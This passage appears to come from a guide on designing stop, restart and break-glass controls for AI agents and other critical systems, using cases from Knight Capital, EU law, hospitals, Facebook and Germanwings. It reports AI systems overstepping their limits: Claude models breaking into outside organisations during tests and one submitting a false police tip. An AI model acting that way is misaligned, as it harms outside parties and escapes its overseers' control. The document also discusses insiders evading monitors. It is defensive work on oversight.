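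A duty officer can decide faster whether to stop a system if the company has settled in advance how sure he must be that an alarm is real. Suppose an agent that pays a wholesaler's suppliers loses $2,000 a minute when it misbehaves, and stopping it costs $100 a minute in lost business. Stopping it has the lower expected cost whenever the chance that the alarm is real is above 5% ($100 ÷ $2,000), so the officer should stop it and investigate afterwards even if he thinks the alarm is probably false. If stopping it cost $1,000 a minute, the threshold would be 50%.

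### One person to stop, two to restart

In an asymmetric design, any one of several people may stop a system, but two must approve its restart. People usually have to stop a system in a hurry and with poor information. By the time they want to restart it, they can read the logs and reach a colleague for the second approval. Restarts have the stricter rule because a mistaken restart lets the harm resume, whereas a mistaken stop loses some business.

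The rule also restrains a rogue insider who wants the system to keep running. Without it, an engineer who is stealing through the refund agent could undo a colleague's stop within seconds. At least one of the two people who approve the restart should have had no part in giving the agent its task.

With four people on call, waiting for a second approver keeps the agent off for an extra 3.3 minutes on average, which costs about $330 if the shop loses $100 a minute. With only two people on call, one may sleep through the alert. If the agent then stays off for six hours, the shop loses $36,000. A small company could instead let one person restart the agent in a limited mode, for example with refunds capped at $20, until a colleague is available.

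Microsoft's position supports letting one person stop a model. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Nadella (2026) says an authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task. A company that requires two approvals for a stop would not meet this standard when only one approver was available. Nadella also tells companies to assume from the start that the model is compromised, so the stop has to work without the model's cooperation. He does not say who the authorised person should be or who may restart the model.

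The more people who can stop a system, the more often someone will stop it by mistake. If 20 people have the right and each stops the system by mistake once every two years, the shop will have ten mistaken stops a year. At ten minutes each, they cost a total of $10,000 a year. In the earlier example, a runaway agent that nobody stopped cost $200,000, so the wide access pays for itself if it prevents one such loss in 20 years.

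A malicious stop is a bigger problem because an insider can choose the busiest day of the year and stop the agent again each time his colleagues restart it. Every stop should therefore send everyone on call an alert naming the person who made it. That person should have no veto over the restart, and after a second unexplained stop, any two colleagues should be able to suspend his right to stop the agent.

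One person's right to stop an agent should not extend to its monitor, because stopping the monitor lets the agent keep working unobserved. The shop can make the agent pause whenever the monitor stops. A rogue insider could then take the agent offline by stopping the monitor, but could not hide a theft that way. The nightly comparison of refunds with returned goods should also run even when the agent is stopped, since the engineer in the original theft stopped the agent to avoid that comparison.

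### Systems that are dangerous to stop

Stopping a coding agent usually causes only a delay, but some jobs are dangerous to leave half done. If the agent is moving customer records between databases, a sudden stop may leave some records in both and others in neither. The company can divide such jobs into small steps, have a program either complete or undo each one, and let the stop take effect between steps. The two-person restart should apply only to emergency stops. An agent that pauses 50 times a day to ask its engineer a question should be able to resume once the engineer answers, without a second person's approval.

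Stopping a chatbot cuts off all its users at once, so an employee may hesitate to do it for fear of losing his job. In July 2025, xAI's staff took at least three hours to turn Grok off after noticing its antisemitic posts. The company has not explained whether they lacked the authority or hesitated to use it. A written promise not to punish staff for honest mistakes helps, as does a less drastic option, such as stopping the chatbot from posting in public while private conversations continue.

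The harm from stopping a hospital's AI system can grow with time. Suppose a system sorts brain scans so that doctors see probable strokes first. Thirty scans arrive each hour, and staff can sort 20 by hand. Ten minutes after a stop, fewer than two scans are waiting to be sorted, but after an eight-hour night there are 80. One nurse can therefore reasonably stop a system that is putting strokes at the bottom of the list, but the restart can't wait until morning for a second approver. The hospital needs either two approvers on duty at all hours or a rule that one may restart the system if a doctor checks its sorting.

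An AI that adjusts equipment on a power network is harder still to stop safely. Freezing the equipment at its last settings is not safe, because demand keeps changing. Stopping the AI has to transfer control to a simpler program or to human operators, who need regular practice to take over with little warning. Without such a substitute, a single mistaken or late stop could cause a blackout. It would be better not to give the AI control until the substitute is ready.

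### Stopping only part of a system

Many emergencies call for less than a full stop. The shop could use these four steps:

| Step | What it stops | Who may take it | Who may reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block one action | A single refund | The monitor, automatically | One analyst |
| Pause one agent | Everything that agent is doing | Anyone on call | Two people |
| Revoke one credential | Every program that uses that password or key | Anyone on call | Two people, who issue a new one |
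| Stop all agents | All automatic refunds | Anyone on call, with an alert to everyone | Two people, one from another team |

Programs are better suited to the small steps than the large ones because they raise many false alarms. The monitor in the earlier example produced 1,008 flags a day, of which eight were real. Stopping all the agents at every flag would halt them every 86 seconds on average, while blocking only the flagged actions would delay 1,000 harmless actions out of a million. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an automatic stop that blocks an action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

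Revoking a credential is useful when an agent ignores instructions or nobody knows where it is running, because outside services will then reject its requests. This works well only if each agent has its own credential. If 30 agents share one, revoking it stops all 30. If the agent uses an engineer's credential, revoking it also locks out the engineer, who may be best able to help.

A small stop can miss part of the problem. If three agents are cheating and the duty officer pauses the one he knows about, the other two will continue. When he isn't sure how far the problem reaches, he should start with the largest stop the company can tolerate and then restart the parts that turn out to be sound.

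### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On August 1, 2012, the American brokerage Knight Capital lost more than $460 million from 45 minutes of unintended trading, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission's case against the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

The fault arose a few days earlier, when Knight was installing new code on eight servers that sent orders to the stock market. A technician missed one server, and no second technician checked the work. That server still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders switched it on. The function should have stopped sending orders once it had filled the customer's order. But in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted how much had been bought or sold, without testing whether the function still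 worked. As a result, 212 customer orders became millions of orders to the market.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| From July 27 | Knight installs the new code in stages and misses one server |
| August 1, 8:01 a.m. | An internal system starts emailing staff about an error; 97 emails go out before the market opens |
| 9:30 | The market opens, and senior staff see an unusually large position building up |
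| After 9:30 | Staff look for the fault while the orders continue, and remove the new code from the seven correct servers |
| About 10:15 | The unwanted orders stop |

Knight missed a chance to prevent the losses during the 89 minutes before the market opened. It had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. But senior staff noticed the growing position at 9:30, and most of the delay came after that. The position appeared in an account with a $2 million limit, but the monitoring screen these staff used didn't display the limit, and exceeding it didn't stop the orders. They also couldn't quickly tell where the trades were coming from.

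The SEC found that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Staff tried to repair the system while it was running instead of disconnecting it, and losses averaged about $10 million a minute. Even if disconnecting had cost $1 million a minute, it would have been worth doing once staff saw a 10% chance of a fault this serious. Nothing in the SEC's findings suggests anyone was waiting for a second approval.

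The attempted repair removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then fell back on the old function and began to send unwanted orders too. A duty officer should be able to roll back a system alone, but only after stopping it, because the old version may also do harm. Two people can then check that version before they approve the restart.

The SEC also concluded that a written procedure requiring a double-check of the installation could have prevented the event. Knight therefore needed a second person to check the change to its servers, when there was plenty of time, and a single person with clear authority to disconnect them. Knight had already had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that fault but did not ask more broadly whether its systems could send unintended orders.

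### Kill switches in European trading law

European law now covers all four steps for firms that trade by algorithm. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), such a firm must have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all markets. It must also know which algorithm, trader or client is behind each order, so it can cancel only one trader's orders. The kill functionality can't reverse completed trades, and firms need a separate plan for managing the positions they still hold. Similarly, stopping the refund agent doesn't recover money it has already paid out.

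To help firms notice problems, the regulation requires real-time monitoring of an algorithm by both the trader in charge of it and a risk control function that does not report to the trader. The monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of the event. Firms also need a policy on when to use the kill functionality. If the policy is specific enough, it should shorten the time it takes to decide whether to use it.

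The most useful rule on authorisation concerns compliance staff, who check that the firm obeys the law. At all times, they must either have the kill functionality themselves or be in contact with somebody who does. An observer without the right to intervene can therefore always reach someone who has it. Firms must periodically test their emergency contact procedures, including those for outside trading hours, to make sure that somebody answers.

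The law also makes it easier to stop trading than to resume it. After an algorithm has repeated a strategy a set number of times, the system must switch off automatically and stay off until a designated member of staff turns it on again. A firm may send an order that its own controls have blocked only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the request and a designated person must authorise it. Overriding a safeguard therefore takes two parties and restarting after an automatic stop takes one person, while the regulation sets no minimum number of people for using the kill functionality.

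Firms must also be able to shut an algorithm down without causing disorder in the market, and must test their arrangements every year. An abrupt stop can itself cause damage, as it can in the power network.

A trading firm's orders pass through a market that can stop them if the firm's own staff fail to act. The rulebook of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) requires a trading venue's compliance staff to have access to the venue's kill functionality or direct contact with the people who do. Most AI agents lack this safeguard, since an agent may work across hundreds of websites with no market in between. The closest equivalent is the provider of the agent's model, which can refuse to answer the agent's requests, so a firm that rents a model should find out in advance whom to call in an emergency.

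### What the EU AI Act will require

The EU's AI Act will apply less detailed duties to a much wider range of systems, those it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. Under the current text of the human oversight rule, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must supply these systems in a form that lets overseers monitor their operation, interpret their output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. Overseers must also be able to halt the system in a safe state, through a stop button or something similar.

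It makes sense to require that overseers be able to interpret a system's output as well as stop the system. A recruiter who can't tell that the software is rejecting good candidates has no reason to stop it. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of their own tendency to rely too much on the output.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires firms that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An overseer who has to call a manager before stopping a system arguably lacks that authority, although this isn't explicit in the law. If a firm has reason to think that a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend its use and inform the provider and the regulator without undue delay. The article sets no limit in minutes and has no rule about who may approve a restart. Firms may organise their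 own staff, so they could adopt the asymmetric design.

They must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. That is a short time for catching insiders, because the typical fraud in the ACFE's cases ran for twelve months. A firm that kept logs only for the minimum period would have lost those from the first six months of such a fraud by the time it noticed.

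The Act requires a second person's check in one situation, when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features. A firm may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. If a stadium's cameras identify a visitor as a banned fan, for example, two members of staff would have to confirm the match before turning him away. This requirement would not delay stopping the cameras.

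The rule is weaker than it first appears. Both people may come from the same organisation, and one may be the system's operator, according to the Act's explanatory text as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The operator could therefore tell a colleague that the match looks right and ask him to agree. The word "separately" should rule this out, but the nurses in the children's hospital hardly ever checked independently either. The Act also waives the second check in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to an arrest or a deportation, if the check is disproportionate under EU or national law.

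None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027, for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including recruitment and remote identification. For AI in products covered by other safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is August 2, 2028. A system in use by the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A company that starts selling recruitment software in November 2027 could therefore omit the stop button until it significantly changes the design.

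Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems had come out by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that Parliament's research service updated that month. Developers can't yet look up what counts as an adequate stop button or a safe state.

### Which step took the time

Reports of AI incidents seldom give a time for each of the four steps, but they often show roughly where the delay was. Anthropic contained the contractors' access to its models within 90 minutes of learning about it. But The Next Web reports that the route had been open for several weeks and that Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip. If it was open for three weeks, the 90 minutes were 0.3% of the total. A second approval that added half an hour would hardly have mattered, but Anthropic might have contained the access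 weeks earlier if it had had its own alarm.

Anthropic had an even longer gap on the same platforms, from May 2025 to April 2026, when a setting meant only for internal use switched off the filters against biological weapons for roughly 50,000 people. According to The Next Web, the setting also switched off the record of what the filters would have flagged, so nobody reviewing flags could have noticed. Anthropic later searched the conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse. No single setting should be able to switch off both a safeguard and the monitoring that would show it is off.

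The cybersecurity tests in which Claude models broke into outside systems followed the same pattern. Anthropic began to review its transcripts on July 23, 2026, and stopped all such tests that day. The earliest of the three incidents it then reported dated from April. Anthropic started the review only because of OpenAI's incident, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. The AI-assisted search of roughly 141,000 transcripts also missed some transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while gathering material for METR and which revealed a fourth incident, from January. The Texas congressman Greg Casar has asked the company who was responsible for reviewing its network logs before July 23, which matters because a right to observe is of little use unless someone is responsible for exercising it.

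In another case, a stop would not have helped because the action took only a moment and was over before anyone noticed. In July 2026, during internal use or testing at Anthropic, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Only a check before the action, such as a block on sending forms to outside websites, could have prevented it.

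The table sets these cases beside Knight and two earlier ones.

| Case | From the start of the harm to noticing | From noticing to stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | Almost no time | About 45 minutes |
| OpenAI agent that contacted an outside chatbot | 15 minutes | About 2.5 hours |
| Grok, July 2025 | Overnight | At least three hours |
| Contractors' access to Claude | Several weeks | 90 minutes |
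| Anthropic's cybersecurity tests | Three months or more | Less than a day |
| False police tip | Up to two months | Nothing left to stop |

In the three Anthropic cases, noticing the problem took nearly all the time. At Knight, OpenAI and xAI, the delay came afterwards. Knight's staff were still trying to work out what was wrong, but neither OpenAI nor xAI has published enough to show how long deciding and authorising each took. For example, somebody at OpenAI may have spent two of those 2.5 hours waiting for permission. If companies published a time for each of the four steps, outsiders could tell whether approvals were causing delays. The cases are a biased sample, since companies are more willing to publish a fast response than a slow one.

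Sometimes the decision to stop a system comes from outside the company. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Government officials took over deciding on and authorising the stop, and Anthropic only had to carry it out. The 19-day wait until the models returned on July 1 was what mattered to customers.

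A government order withdrawing a model from sale works like a two-party restart, with the government as one of the parties. This is useful if a company is too eager to put a dangerous model back on sale. But officials lose nothing while the model is off, so they have less reason to hurry even if the order was a mistake. A hospital that relied on the model would need a substitute for weeks rather than minutes.

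Whoever orders a stop should therefore state, as soon as they can, what would justify a restart. Casar writes that OpenAI quarantined a model and held back a large training run while it validated its safeguards. Validating the safeguards is a definite condition that the engineers can work towards and the two people who must approve the restart can check.

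## Emergency access when approvers cannot be reached

A company that requires two approvals has to decide what happens when one approver doesn't answer. In the version of its guidance that Thiergart and colleagues reproduce, NIST advises organisations to consider the risk of dual authorization "when immediate responses are necessary to ensure public and environmental safety". Another version, reproduced in Tenable's *AC 3(2)*, states instead that organisations do not require two approvals in such cases.

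A flat exemption is easy to apply during an emergency, but a rogue insider could call almost anything a safety emergency. Weighing the risk takes more work and has to happen beforehand. Both versions also mention only public and environmental safety, so they would cover the ambulance service's call-sorting system but not the shop's refund agent, which can only lose money.

Many organisations use break-glass access instead. One person may skip the normal approval, but doing so raises an alarm and a colleague reviews it afterwards.

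### How to break the glass

*Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues in Google's book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, describes a "breakglass" mechanism that bypasses the authorisation system completely. The name comes from fire alarms behind a pane of glass. Engineers need such a mechanism partly because the authorisation system can break. After a bad update, it may refuse everybody, including the people who could repair it.

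The company first decides who may use the mechanism. Barrett and colleagues generally recommend limiting it to the engineers responsible for keeping a service running. For access to the internal network, they also recommend limiting it to "panic rooms" with extra physical security, so that someone with a stolen password would still have to get into the room. New York's rules for shared patient records also limit when emergency access is allowed. According to HealtheConnections' *Break the Glass Emergency Access FAQs* (2024), the patient must be having a medical emergency, and a practitioner or ambulance technician must judge that the record may matter for treatment. The user must be one of these professionals or work under the immediate direction of one.

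An override that unlocks everything can help in emergencies nobody predicted, but it also lets a tired engineer make an outage worse with one typing error. Broad access is also hard to review. A log entry showing that someone opened an administrator's session does not show what they did in it, and Barrett and colleagues warn that a knowledgeable insider can easily get around many tools that record sessions. An override button that only disconnects one data centre leaves a much clearer record.

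The access should then expire automatically. In Australia's national health record system, emergency access lasts up to five days, according to the Australian Digital Health Agency. Five days may suit the care of a hospital patient, but an engineer isolating a server could manage with an hour and ask again if they need longer.

*A Case Study of Break the Glass in Healthcare*, by Farinha, Cruz-Correia and colleagues, describes how a hospital in Porto combines the alert, the record and the review. Portuguese law restricts access to genetic information, and the hospital authorised 11 doctors to see it. When anyone else tries to open a genetic report, a warning appears, and the user must either turn back or give a reason. The system records the user, the report, the time and the choice, even if the user turns back. Every week it emails a summary to the user's superior. HealtheConnections also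 provides an outside check, because the organisation must tell the patient about the access within ten days and explain how to request a log of who looked.

A weekly email is too slow for an AI company, where an insider could misuse emergency access and leave the country by the weekend. The system should alert everyone on call at once, and someone other than the user should review the case by the end of the next working day. Google usually leaves such reviews to the user's own team, which may go through the week's cases at a meeting. Teammates know the work well enough to notice when a colleague keeps using the override to access something he doesn't need. They may also be his friends, so it helps that Google has a central team that looks for security breaches across the company. Barrett and colleagues recommend linking each use to a ticket or case number, which a program can check, instead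 of a typed explanation.

### When the exception becomes routine

Hospitals have the best evidence on how people use overrides. Most safety-critical systems refuse access when there is doubt, but hospitals tend to allow it because a doctor who can't see a record may harm the patient.

In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, Rostad and Edsberg (2006) examined the logs of a hospital record system and concluded that too many staff used the override, too often, for it to count as an exception. Røstad's later doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems*, covered eight Norwegian hospitals. Hystad (2014), in *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal*, a master's thesis on access to patient records, reports that in one month staff used the general override 54,096 times, for 17% of all record views, and a separate function reserved for real emergencies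 67 times.

The share of access that relies on an override depends on whether one counts records or views. Yeng, Nweke and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, mention a Norwegian study in which staff had used an override to open about half of 100,000 patients' records. A record counts towards that half after a single override, even if all its other views were ordinary, so the share of views that used an override could be much lower.

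Hystad also counted overrides at a hospital trust in southern Norway. Staff made 33,577 in August and September 2013, including 180 through the emergency function. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each, reviewing them all would take about 2,800 hours, or nine people working full time for two months. Reviewing only the 180 emergency cases would take 15 hours. If the trust instead checked a random 1% of all overrides, an employee who had misused the override three times would have a 3% chance of being asked about any of them.

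The reasons staff give also become less useful. Hystad cites a project at an Oslo hospital in which a third of the heaviest users did not deliberately choose a reason from the list. If thousands of honest entries have the wrong reason, a reviewer can't treat a wrong reason as suspicious. Snooping does happen, and in a survey of 395 Norwegian doctors, medical secretaries and radiographers, 17.6% admitted reading a patient's record at least once without a professional reason.

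But the access rules seem mostly to blame, rather than the staff. In the same survey, 26.5% said missing access had kept them from doing their work. Patients move between departments faster than administrators can update permissions, so staff override the rules to treat them. Barrett and colleagues regard frequent emergency access for the same task as a sign that engineers need a safer ordinary way to do it. If an AI company's engineers use emergency access every week to restart a stuck server, the company should give them a restart button that works without it.

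Review can also deter honest people from legitimate access. In the Norwegian survey, about 5% of staff had at least once avoided reading something they should have read because the log would show it. In a survey of 264 staff at another Norwegian hospital, 14.7% agreed at least partly that the log had stopped them in this way. A duty officer who expects an interrogation may hesitate to use the override when he should, so reviewers should first ask what happened rather than why he broke the rules.

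In Porto, the warning discouraged some people but did not change the share of accesses made by staff outside the authorised group. In *Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses*, Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues compared the periods before and after the hospital introduced the warning in May 2009. Before, staff outside the group made 842 of the 1,001 recorded accesses (84%). Afterwards, until the end of 2012, they made 3,071 of 3,638 (also 84%) and abandoned another 2,537 attempts after seeing the warning. Some of these attempts probably came from curious people who changed their minds, but Farinha and colleagues note that new users may have mistaken the warning for a fault and tried again. One frequent user typed 124 times that they had requested the patient's test. If that was true, the hospital should have added this person to the authorised list.

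A rarely used override can escape scrutiny too. In March 2019, staff used the emergency function of Australia's health record system 205 times, or in 0.1% of accesses, according to *Third party minimum cyber compliance for My Health Record skipped* (2019). Only 8.2% of these uses were on records with restrictions, so in about 188 of them there was nothing to override. The country's audit office found that staff used the function as intended in only 8.2% of cases, as quoted in PortSwigger's *Audit finds centralized database puts patient privacy at risk*.

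The agency in charge asked healthcare providers to explain each use of emergency access in writing. But according to Government News, neither the agency nor the providers had reported any case to the Information Commissioner, although the auditors thought some cases might have broken the rules. In a survey by the privacy regulator, OAIC, fewer than 13% of responding organisations reviewed their access logs. Reviewing a month's 205 cases at five minutes each would have taken 17 hours, so there were not too many to review. An AI company needs to name the person who will review its overrides, even if it has only three a year.

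### Locked out at Facebook

On October 4, 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline for about six hours. Santosh Janardhan, Facebook's head of infrastructure, explained the cause the next day. During routine maintenance, engineers issued a command to check the capacity of the network that linked the company's data centres. A bug in the program that should have blocked the command let it through, and it disconnected all the data centres. The servers that tell the rest of the internet how to find Facebook then withdrew from the internet, as they were designed to do when they lost contact with the data centres.

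The engineers could not repair the fault remotely because the normal network and the backup route were both down. Many of their repair tools also depended on the address system, which was unavailable. The company sent people to the data centres, but it had made the buildings hard to enter and the routers hard to alter, even for someone standing next to them. The secure access procedures took extra time.

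Janardhan thought better security every day was worth a slower recovery from a rare failure. That view is reasonable for a social network but would be much harder to defend for a hospital. His account gives no figure for how much of the six hours the security procedures took, so we can't tell from this case how much they delayed recovery.

Facebook had run "storm" drills in which it switched off a service, a data centre or a whole region. Janardhan said the drills helped engineers restore services without a dangerous surge in demand for electricity. But the company had never practised losing the entire network between its data centres.

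An emergency route should not depend on anything the emergency may have broken, such as the chat system that carries requests to the approvers. Google Cloud advises customers to create emergency accounts that skip the usual company-wide sign-on. These accounts aren't tied to individual employees, so the log shows which account acted but not who was using it. A company could keep the password in a safe that records who opened it, and change the password after each use.

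### The locked door on Germanwings flight 9525

Facebook's security measures slowed people whom everyone wanted to let in, whereas on Germanwings flight 9525 the only person who could open the cockpit door wanted to keep it shut.

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, airlines fitted cockpit doors that attackers could not easily break down. The crew outside had an emergency code in case both pilots lost consciousness. On the Airbus A320, entering the code sounded a buzzer in the cockpit for 15 seconds and then unlocked the door for five seconds, unless a pilot inside moved a switch to "lock", which also disabled the keypad for at least five minutes. The switch allowed pilots to keep out a hijacker who had forced a flight attendant to reveal the code.

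On March 24, 2015, the captain of a flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf left the cockpit. The co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet and kept the door locked. According to the French accident investigators, the captain asked to re-enter about six and a half minutes before the crash, which killed all 150 people on board. The cockpit recorder picked up knocking, calls to open the door and heavy blows against it.

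Three days later, the European Aviation Safety Agency recommended that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times. When one pilot left, a flight attendant usually came in. The attendant could not fly the plane but could open the door, which takes far less expertise than judging a change to a monitor.

In 2016 the agency relaxed its advice and let each airline decide after assessing the risks. Lufthansa, which owned Germanwings, and other German airlines dropped the rule in 2017. Lufthansa argued that the rule had not made flights safer and had created a new risk, because the cockpit door opened more often and stayed open longer while people changed places. That argument may be right, but two years of experience could hardly test it. Pilots so rarely crash airliners on purpose that Europe would probably have had no such crash in those years with or without the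 rule.

The "lock" switch gave whoever was inside a veto over emergency access. An aircraft needs someone to have that veto because hijackers can steal the code, and nobody on the ground can open the door. But at an AI company, if an administrator is stealing weights, colleagues in another building can disconnect his machines, provided that he can't refuse or cancel their emergency access. Terry Childs locked San Francisco out without an override, so the company should also make sure that nobody can use one to lock out everyone else.

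### One approver asleep

Suppose an AI company has two people on call at night, and either can stop an agent or block a connection without the other's approval. One night, the monitor reports that an administrator's account is sending a model's weights to an unknown address. One of them blocks the connection, but a new one opens a few seconds later, so he wants to disconnect the whole data centre. The company normally requires both people on call to agree to this because it would cut off thousands of customers, but his colleague has switched off her phone.

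As in the earlier example of a 2-terabyte file, the copy takes 27 minutes. If the officer has to wait half an hour before he may act alone, the thief will have the whole file. If he waits three minutes and the disconnection takes one more, the thief will have 15% of it. A colleague who takes ten minutes to answer on average has only a 26% chance of answering within three, and this colleague's phone is off. When harm happens this fast, the officer should be able to act at once while the system keeps paging his colleague.

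The company can allow this safely if the override only ever takes access away.

| Action | Can one person use the override? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a service or a training run | Yes | Two colleagues can restart it |
| Isolate a server or a data centre | Yes | Two colleagues can reconnect it |
| Revoke an account or a key | Yes, except those of other people on call | Two colleagues can issue a new one |
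| Restart, reconnect or restore access | No | It could undo a colleague's attempt to stop a theft |
| Export weights | **No** | Nobody can recall a copy |
| Delete logs | **No** | The reviewer would lose the evidence |
| Disable or loosen a monitor | **No** | Nobody would see what happened next |

With these limits, a rogue insider who invents an emergency can cause an outage but can't use the override to steal the weights or hide what he did. If disconnecting the data centre costs $100,000 an hour and it takes two hours to find two people to reconnect it, the false emergency costs $200,000. That is far less than the $50 million that a stolen copy of the weights cost in the earlier example.

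The three refusals in bold will sometimes obstruct honest people. If a data centre is on fire, someone may want to move the weights out immediately. The company can avoid that choice by making an encrypted backup elsewhere in advance, with two approvals. If a log has accidentally captured customers' passwords, the officer can block everyone from reading it and leave the deletion until morning. If a broken monitor is sending its reviewers too many false alarms, the maintainer can move the alarms to a separate queue, as described earlier, without switching anything off.

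Keeping restarts out of the override is riskier where a long stop is dangerous, as at the hospital that sorts brain scans. Such an organisation needs either two approvers awake or a supervised restart agreed beforehand, whatever its override allows.

### Needing the override less often

The simplest alternative is to put more people on call. In the earlier calculation, going from two people to four cut the failure rate for getting two approvals from 19% to 0.37%, and six people would bring it below 0.01%. But if one emergency in 200 also takes down the paging system, as could easily have happened at Facebook, the failure rate is 0.87% with four people and 0.51% with six, and it stays above 0.5% however many people are added. Once four people are on call, adding a second way to reach them helps more than adding a fifth person.

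Two people can also approve an action in advance. They might sign a rule that anyone on call may disconnect the data centre if the monitor reports more than 50 gigabytes going to an unapproved address. With that rule, the duty officer in the earlier example would not have needed the override. Review is easier too, because the reviewer only has to check whether the condition was met. Such rules cover only emergencies that somebody foresaw. They go out of date as the network changes, so they should expire after a few months unless two people sign them again.

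When no approver can be reached, a program can approve the request instead. Google Cloud lets customers appoint software that approves temporary access after checking the request against a ticket. The software is available at any hour, but a requester who can also write the ticket can in effect approve their own request. It would be safer for the program to check for an alarm from a monitor that the requester can't edit.

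An automatic stop removes people from the decision. At 10 gigabits a second, 50 gigabytes leave in 40 seconds, so a program that disconnects the data centre at that limit would have saved 97.5% of the file before the duty officer could act. But it would also disconnect customers whenever an engineer forgot to register a legitimate transfer, and an attacker who learned the limit could trigger it on purpose. A program can reasonably block the suspicious connection while a person decides whether to disconnect the data centre. Approval in advance is better for large actions that the company can foresee, with break-glass access for the rest.

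Any of these arrangements can fail without anyone noticing until it is needed, so Barrett and colleagues want the teams that run a service to test its break-glass mechanism regularly. A useful drill would start at an unexpected hour. The organiser would switch off the chat system and tell one approver to ignore the phone, then time each of the four steps from alarm to stop. The teams should practise on a copy of the system, so that a mistake doesn't cut off real customers, but use the real phones, passwords and safe.

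One successful drill is weak evidence that the emergency route is reliable. If the route fails one time in ten, a single drill has a 90% chance of missing the problem, while twelve monthly drills have a 72% chance of exposing it. The organiser should also sometimes have an employee use the override when there is no emergency, to check whether the reviewer asks about it the next day.
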